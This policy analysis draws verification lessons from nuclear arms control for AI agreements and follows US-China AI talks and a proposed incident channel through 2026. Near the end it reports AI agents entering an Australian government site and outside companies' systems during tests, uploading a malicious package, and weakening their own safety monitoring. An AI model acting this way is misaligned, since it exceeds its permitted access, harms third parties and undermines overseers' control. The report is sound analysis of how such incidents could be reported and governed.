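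An inspection quota that suited a slow nuclear competition could be far too low for AI. Suppose Russia had put undeclared warheads on 5% of its missiles and the Americans had checked ten missiles a year at random. Their chance of finding at least one such missile in a year would have been 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is 12% a quarter, just above the 11% minimum in the earlier example with slow AI progress. With fast progress, the minimum was 43%, and ten checks a year would have met it only if Russia had overloaded about a fifth of its missiles or more.

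The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department called this a serious compliance concern, though it did not conclude that Russia's conduct threatened American security. Satellites and other intelligence were good enough to detect a rapid build-up without inspections,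 which would mainly have helped to settle the smaller doubts.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister said afterwards that his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

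President Trump wants a new treaty, preferably one that includes China. The US Defense Department estimates China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. Liang reports that China's disarmament ambassador refused to join negotiations "at this stage" and said that the two larger powers had to cut first. China is also behind in AI and could respond to proposed AI limits in much the same way.

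Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) is critical of the promise because the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The association campaigns for disarmament and sets a high standard for progress, but negotiations had still not begun by early December.

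### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The IAEA has a different task. Its inspectors check that governments which have renounced nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian reactors and fuel plants. The routine has four steps:

1. **Declaration.** The government lists its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit to confirm the design.
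2. **Material accounting.** Operators record everything that enters or leaves each area of a plant and take stock at regular intervals.
3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure the same material again at every visit.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the books with what they find. They count items, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

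The central sum in material accounting is simple:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Nuclear material accounts rarely balance exactly in a plant that processes powders or liquids, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. The IAEA therefore has to decide how large a discrepancy matters and how quickly inspectors should find it. It judges size against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. Its deadline for detection, the "timeliness goal", is based on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts.

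| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These goals reflect the previous section's reasoning about detection delays. The closer a material is to being usable in a bomb, the less time inspectors have.

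Accounting is weakest at very large plants. If a reprocessing plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Seals, cameras and frequent visits have to make up for this.

Iraq exposed a more basic gap. Inspectors visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings at the same centre and at undeclared sites elsewhere. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere.

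The IAEA took six years to close the gap in its written rules. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that governments can choose to adopt. Governments that adopt it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can demand access at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

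Outsiders remained important for detecting secret programmes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which examines five security regimes, recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and inspectors followed up. A 2015 agreement then limited Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief. Inspections were reliable, and IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, but this did not stop the United States from withdrawing in 2018. Iran gradually reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

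### A ban without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon expanded its bioweapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Wasil and colleagues report that Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it for use on intercontinental missiles.

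Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a laboratory leak but had no right to inspect the site, and the scale of the programme emerged only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had complied with the treaty. It had ended its own programme in 1969 but had no agreed way to prove this, and Soviet participants later recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating too.

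Negotiators tried for years to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, it objected that a cheat could still hide a great deal in undeclared laboratories and that the visits might expose companies' secrets. On this view, the proposed inspections were both too weak and too intrusive, and Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts no deal under those conditions.

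Chemistry is also a largely civilian industry, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors visit declared plants, including China's. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the accused government cannot refuse. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a failed accusation would have been embarrassing. Detection also deters violations only if some punishment is likely to follow, and when investigators found that Syria had continued to use chemical weapons after joining, Russia used its Security Council veto to protect it.

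The Partial Test Ban and SALT I held without inspectors because each government could check compliance from outside the others' territory. Wasil and colleagues conclude from their cases that verification is essential, which is right for biological weapons but too strong as a general rule.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds the comparison valuable mainly as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas, and much less as a template. Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits.

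The nuclear analogy works best for scarce physical inputs and large sites. Advanced chips correspond to enriched uranium, and the largest data centres to missile silos. Mauricio Baker argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Unlike uranium, though, chips emit no radiation, so inspectors could not learn what a room used to contain by swabbing its surfaces.

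The most serious difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. An inspector who finds eight kilograms of plutonium knows that nobody else has that material, but a model's weights can exist in a hundred places at once, and sealing the original would not affect the copies. Controls on chips can therefore slow the training of new models but do much less to contain existing ones.

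Compute is also hard to account for precisely, and as in a large reprocessing plant, a small percentage error could conceal a dangerous amount. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has over a million H100-equivalents. If its operator could not account for 1% of them, the missing chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 30% of their peak speed, enough to train the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

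Civilian use and private ownership are less of an obstacle to inspection than critics suggest. IAEA inspectors work mostly in civilian plants, chemical inspectors visit private companies, and Soviet inspectors once lived beside an American firm's factory. The new problem with AI is that the same file contains both the most commercially valuable secrets and the dangerous capability. New START inspectors could count warheads under covers, but counting chips reveals only how much computing a site can do. Whether devices can show more without exposing the model is a separate technical question.

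The speed of AI progress is a deeper problem. A significant quantity of plutonium has been eight kilograms for decades because it depends on physics, but the compute needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that had once needed 9 × 10²⁶. A fixed limit would therefore steadily loosen, much as the SALT I freeze did when each launcher began to carry more warheads.

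Shared fear of AI is also weaker than shared fear of nuclear weapons was. Governments negotiated about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and again in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war. Hatz cites research that traces the later Non-Proliferation Treaty to a time when both superpowers felt vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. AI has had no comparable event yet, so ambitious limits are unlikely for now, though more modest measures such as hotlines require less fear.

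### Lessons for an AI agreement

The Partial Test Ban supports the case for placing limits on things each government can already detect, such as very large data centres. But nuclear testing moved underground after the ban, so negotiators should first ask where AI developers would go instead. If a limit covered only the largest sites, companies might spread training across many smaller ones.

A joint test of inspection methods is the easiest precedent to repeat within two years. American and Chinese engineers could test a way of checking chips at one site in each country, with no secret models present and without their governments first agreeing on a limit. The 1988 experiment took nine months when relations were improving quickly, so a similar project might take longer today. Even if the test failed, both governments would learn which agreements they couldn't check.

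The INF Treaty and New START offer a practical way to narrow inspections. Inspectors stayed at the factory gate under the INF Treaty and counted covered warheads under New START, and neither task required them to understand how the weapon worked. Hatz cites a study that uses the INF Treaty to argue for making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. The chips in a declared data centre could carry identifiers, as New START missiles did, so that inspectors could check a random sample against a list.

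Iraq is the strongest warning against relying on that list alone. An agreement on declared data centres would also need intelligence, chip sales records and short-notice visits to look for undeclared ones. Defectors and exiles exposed the Soviet and Iranian programmes, which is a reason to protect people inside AI companies who report violations.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model for any promise that a government would gain a lot by breaking and could break in secret. It still established that biological weapons were illegitimate, which is why the Soviet Union denied its programme. A similar ban on some uses of AI could have the same effect on what governments admit to, but no government should reduce its defences because of such a ban.

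Experience with New START suggests that negotiators of an AI agreement should plan for unrelated political disputes from the start. Russia stopped inspections over Ukraine, which had nothing to do with warhead counts, and a dispute over Taiwan could similarly disrupt inspections between the United States and China. Each government should therefore keep enough intelligence of its own to detect a large breach if the inspectors have to leave. A private commission like the one under SALT I would also help, provided that both sides kept attending. Russia stopped convening New START's commission at about the time it began refusing inspections.

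## Government talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, and most of their talks so far have been about what to discuss. Soviet and American officials, by contrast, already had a treaty when they argued over missile silos in the SALT I commission. More than two years passed between the first official US-China meeting on AI risks and the second.

Before such a meeting, the two governments have to settle the agenda, the delegations and the mandate, which is what the delegates may agree to without consulting their leaders. Delegates with a narrow mandate can only exchange views, while those with a wider one can draft a text for their presidents to announce. In a Track 2 dialogue, experts who do not speak for their governments can explore ideas freely but can't commit anyone to them. Official talks need almost no verification, because each side chooses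 what to reveal and a government that hears something false loses little unless it acts on it without checking.

### Geneva and the two-year gap

The first official meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), blames its failure on a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, 2026), adds that the Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift its export controls, while the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks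 in detail.

Both commentaries treat this partly as a staffing problem, but the more basic problem was a disagreement over export controls, which Beijing most wanted to discuss and Washington did not want to bargain over. More Chinese engineers would have improved the technical discussion but would not have settled that disagreement.

Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, attributes their statement to the Geneva dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Officials had negotiated only when and how to announce it. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

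### How the talks restarted

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, so they could protect their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander see the announcement as the turning point in the movement to restart talks. Singer also points to a change in China, where Shanghai AI Lab had begun testing models for extreme risks. An Anthropic cofounder said the lab's results resembled his own company's.

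Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but the Chinese announcement gave no details of their scope. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen weeks.

On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and has only one sentence on AI. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

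The advantage of placing AI in the trade talks is that the trade teams meet regularly and their leaders are senior enough to reach both presidents. However, these teams are used to getting something in return for each concession, and they also handle the chip dispute that helped derail the Geneva talks. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended nearly the opposite arrangement, a standing exchange between technical experts that was kept separate from export controls.

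### One agreement, two texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then gave its own account of what they had agreed. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the State Council used the same wording on AI. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the American and Chinese passages one after the other.

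| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

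The two accounts agree on substance. The difference in timing is minor, although an October meeting would have fit only the American account. The difference in names could matter more in a later agreement, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, while most researchers mean something much narrower. If an agreement restricted "super intelligence" without defining it, either government could claim that its current models were exempt.

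Neither government published the mandate of the talks, a list of participants or a schedule beyond the next exchange. They also did not specify which incidents would justify using the new channel, as Berkowitz noted at the time. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could help stop disputes from escalating. That assessment is fair, since the governments had created a forum for negotiation but had so far settled very little.

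### Shenzhen and Miami

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him saying that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

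A Chinese account of the agenda overlapped with his only in part. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. Its article, republished as Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three likely subjects for November:

- a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
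- rules on which incidents each government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice

Washington and Beijing could sensibly start by agreeing on a common vocabulary, since they can't warn each other about "serious" incidents if they use the word differently. The last item was likely to cause trouble because the United States opposes global rules for AI.

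Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

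It is unclear whether officials held a separate working session of the AI dialogue in November. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (Sing Tao Daily, 2026) reported that Bessent had said in September that the next exchange would be in Shenzhen, and he said in his speech that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a working session. On 24 November, a caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as "set for" that month. The trade talks are better documented. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the new Board of Trade had first met, by video, on 13 November.

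Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their known unfinished business is mostly about trade. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what follows their tariff truce, which ends on 10 January 2027. They have also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The plan could easily include little more than a sentence on AI. A date for the next working session and a list of the agencies taking part would be more useful than another statement of principle.

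### What each government wants and refuses

The Trump administration wants to keep its lead in AI. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails for that reason, even though he had just agreed to the incident channel. Bessent argued in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using in attacks. He also wants to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, which gives Washington a reason to talk to Beijing, because a criminal can do as much harm with a Chinese model as with an American one of similar ability.

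The administration rejects anything that resembles an international regulator. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected a "globalist scheme of control", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This position still allows agreements between the two governments, which some American officials may prefer because they don't require an international regulator.

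China's leaders describe their aims in broader terms. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should each build on their strengths instead of guarding against each other, prevent the misuse of AI together and keep it under human control (Sputnik, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”*, 2026). The phrase about guarding against each other reads most naturally as a complaint about American chip controls. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, had concluded in May that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls and to gain time. Beijing could also be sincerely worried about AI. In late September it officially called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

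Chinese experts have been more explicit about conditions. Their views are not government policy, though they influence the debate inside China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing methods and incidents, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance systems that the United States alone had defined. She wants talks limited to high-risk matters, so that safety does not become a pretext for restricting open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. She also says developing countries must have a role in global AI governance. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and recommends narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises.

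Washington and Beijing therefore agree on only a few goals. Both want to stop third parties from misusing AI, hear about dangerous incidents and keep people in control. They disagree about whether other countries should help write the rules, and most of all about chips.

### Would chips for safety be a good bargain?

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had become an important route for them. Bessent said afterwards that remote access had been "curtailed". Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence.

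The obvious trade would be to relax some of these controls in return for Chinese safety measures. The case for it is that China lacks and wants compute, so offering chips might secure commitments that goodwill would not. Beijing can ignore what it hears in an exchange of views, but it would have a reason to keep its promises if it received something valuable in return. Washington could also stop deliveries after a breach.

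The timing of the deliveries would matter a great deal. Suppose the United States released chips in quarterly batches, each worth v to China, and China accepted safety measures that cost it c a quarter. If the Americans needed L quarters to discover a breach and then stopped the shipments, China would do at least as well by complying when

d^L ≥ c / v

where d is again the weight a government gives to the next quarter. If the measures cost half as much as the chips are worth, the United States would have about six and a half quarters to discover a breach when d is 0.9, and just under two when it is 0.7. A single large delivery would provide no such incentive, because China would already have the chips.

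Some safety measures would be easy to check. Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, so American experts could download a new model and test whether it helps users make a biological weapon. It would be harder for them to check what a developer did with an unreleased model.

Singer nonetheless argues that the United States should refuse to trade chips for safety, as it did in 2024, and MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose such a trade. There are good reasons to agree. Chips would strengthen China's military as well as its companies, and the United States could not recall those it had delivered. Rewarding precautions with chips would also give Beijing a reason to withhold those it might otherwise take for its own benefit. American promises would be hard to believe, because the November controls showed how quickly Washington can change the terms. Some members of Congress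 also want tougher limits in law, which a president could not simply bargain away.

The trade may also be worth less to China than it was in 2024. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expected that further American curbs would speed up China's self-sufficiency. If so, offering older chips would gain Washington few concessions, and it refuses to sell the newest ones. A chips-for-safety deal before the end of 2028 therefore looks unlikely and unwise unless the two governments first find a reliable way to check what the chips do.

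Keeping safety talks separate from export controls is more promising. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, says even an escalation would not prevent cooperation on AI safety. The Shenzhen meeting gives his view some support, since the leaders still met and discussed AI after the new curbs. But it is only one case, and the trade truce gave both leaders other reasons to stay friendly.

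### Can either government bind its companies?

An agreement between governments is of little use if their companies can ignore it. The main American commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary, so the government would need another legal basis to punish a company that broke its commitments.

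On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models under export control law, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable. The episode showed that the US government can keep a model off the market at short notice, but also how unpredictable American policy can be. MacCarthy and Schonander called the episode a setback for stable governance.

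China has more formal power over releases. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Regulators designed these rules largely to control the content the services produce. The measures do not apply to developers that build a model but don't offer it to the public in China. Open-source models create a further gap, because users anywhere can keep and modify the weights after publication. MacCarthy and Schonander still advise Washington not to press China to abandon open models. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the Trump administration encourages open models at home.

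Both governments can therefore block a public launch, but restricting a company's internal work is harder. The Accord's auditors might help in the United States, depending on the standards due in January. China's ruling party has many informal ways to influence companies, but a foreign government can't easily tell whether it is using them. For now, promises about testing before release are much more credible than promises about what developers do inside their data centres. Abiri proposes a suitable next subject for the dialogue: what developers must do before they release a system.

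Some cooperation might also start below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might move slowly and that California could go first. The US Constitution stops states from making treaties, but California has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese authorities. Several of the leading American AI developers are based in California, so even exchanging information about the state's rules could be worthwhile.

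### How much should the talks attempt?

MacCarthy and Schonander propose very modest talks, in which specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. They take this idea from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who calls for "parallel" work, in which each government adopts precautions because it finds them useful. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave red lines and restrictions on releases until later, if ever.

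Singer's plan is similar but gives priority to testing for extreme risks. Tests in both countries are still immature and mostly unstandardised, so experts could learn from each other. He would also involve the American developers, who know the systems best and could warn officials who were about to reveal a commercial or military secret. He acknowledges that the developers have their own interests. They would be advising on talks that might lead to new duties for them.

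Others think this is too little. MacCarthy and Schonander report that McGuire wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to manage crises together and define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, military escalation and model theft. Both proposals address a weakness of exchanging only methods, which helps a cautious government test its systems better but does not restrain one that has decided to take a risk.

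The plan for parallel work is still the most realistic starting point. It needs hardly any verification, because a government that adopts a precaution for its own benefit has nothing to gain by secretly dropping it. But MacCarthy and Schonander go too far when they say the talks should not aim at shared norms. By November the two governments had already announced an incident channel, and Bessent had described an understanding on military decisions. Both go beyond exchanging information, and neither required the long period of confidence-building that the Brookings plan assumes. It is less clear whether officials can turn such announcements into procedures that people would follow.

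Sceptics worry that talks could do harm. Singer concedes that some scepticism, including from former US officials, is appropriate. Senator Blumenthal, for example, fears that China would use talks to steal intellectual property. That risk depends on what experts disclose, and governments can limit it by agreeing on topics in advance and excluding models and code. Sceptics also worry that Beijing will use the prospect of talks to delay export controls. By November, the dialogue had not stopped the United States from tightening its controls, which it did three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

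The risk that talks will create false confidence is harder to dismiss. Leaders can announce a dialogue at a summit and cite it when asked about AI risk, without ever giving their officials a mandate to agree on anything. The Geneva process produced a useful sentence about nuclear weapons, followed by two years without further talks. The new dialogue has more senior backing, but it must compete with a crowded trade agenda, and either president can end it at any time.

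## Warning the other side about an AI incident

In September 2026, Trump and Xi announced a channel for their governments to warn each other of serious AI events, but it is still mostly a promise. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. She points out that the channel has no verification or enforcement.

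Progress since then has been slow. On 20 September, the Americans had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). On 3 October, a week after the summit, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. On 10 November, Bessent listed it among the things both sides "expect" to do (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). In Shenzhen nine days later, Trump said he and Xi wanted "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). By early December, neither government had announced that the line was open.

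### From detection to follow-up

A warning has to pass through six steps, and the September agreement covers very little of the route.

| Step | Settled in September | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A company notices that its model has done something serious | Nothing | What it must watch for, and how long it keeps its logs |
| 2. The company tells its own government | Nothing | Whether it has to, which agency it tells, and by when |
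| 3. Officials judge the event against a threshold | The channel is for "AI incidents" ("SI incidents" in the American text) | What an incident is, and who decides |
| 4. They send a notice to a named office abroad | The line runs directly between the two governments | Which offices, who staffs them at night, and how fast a notice must go out |
| 5. The foreign office confirms receipt | Nothing | The deadline for a reply, and whom to try next if none comes |
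| 6. Both sides follow up | Nothing | Whether the sender must answer questions or share evidence |

Bessent has since said that each country should "promptly" alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about staffing, the threshold for an alert or what should happen after one.

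The most detailed proposal for filling these gaps is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It suggests that the State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Each end would then have diplomats to send messages and engineers to interpret them. The paper favors civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. The Treasury leads the current talks for the United States, so Washington would have to hand the job to the State Department or build the expertise at the Treasury.

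Step 2 is the weakest. Al-Sayed (2026) observes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that governments own their nuclear weapons and so know what to report about them, whereas private companies hold the facts about frontier AI. The US government mostly relies on those companies to volunteer information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, which is far too slow for a crisis. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Karson and Koh still consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would set up the channel now and improve reporting in parallel. That seems right, since the offices can practise before the reporting rules are ready.

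### The Medicare breach, step by step

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reports, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

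Australia is an American ally and has no part in the US-China channel. But suppose the website had belonged to China's health insurance agency:

1. **Detection.** OpenAI would have to notice that one of its agents had wandered out of a training exercise. Agents can produce far more activity than people can read, so this depends on automatic monitoring.
2. **Report.** No federal rule would clearly oblige the company to tell Washington.
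3. **Threshold.** Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. On that definition, officials would close the file. On the American proposal of September, which covered incidents that could affect national security, they would probably send a notice, because the agent had entered a foreign government's system.
4. **Notice.** A few lines would do: when the agent got in, which addresses it used, that it belonged to an American company running a test, and that the company had stopped it. None of this describes how the model works.
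5. **Confirmation.** The Chinese office would acknowledge the message and pass it to the website's operator, who could compare it with the site's own logs.
6. **Follow-up.** Beijing would want to know what the agent had copied and whether it had left any software behind. This is where OpenAI's lawyers and American security officials would start deleting things.

A three-month delay would defeat the purpose of the warning. By then, Chinese investigators could have found the intrusion, traced it to American servers and concluded that it was espionage. An explanation after that would look like an excuse. An incomplete notice sent within a day and corrected later would be better.

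### Which events deserve a warning?

The Medicare case was one of many in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar cases at Meta and Google. OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

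The case that came closest to an armed clash began with a chatbot's mistake, not hacking. In the spring, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. According to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry paid more attention to imaginary disasters than to this incident.

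Three plausible thresholds sort these cases very differently:

| Case | Urgent, large-scale danger | Entry into the other country's systems | Escape from the developer's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model in the Medicare site | No | Yes, if the site had been Chinese | Yes |
| Claude models in outside companies' systems | No | Only if a victim was in China | Arguably, since the error was human |
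| OpenAI agents weakening their monitoring | No | No | Yes |
| False report about the Chinese ship | Only once the boarding began | No | No |

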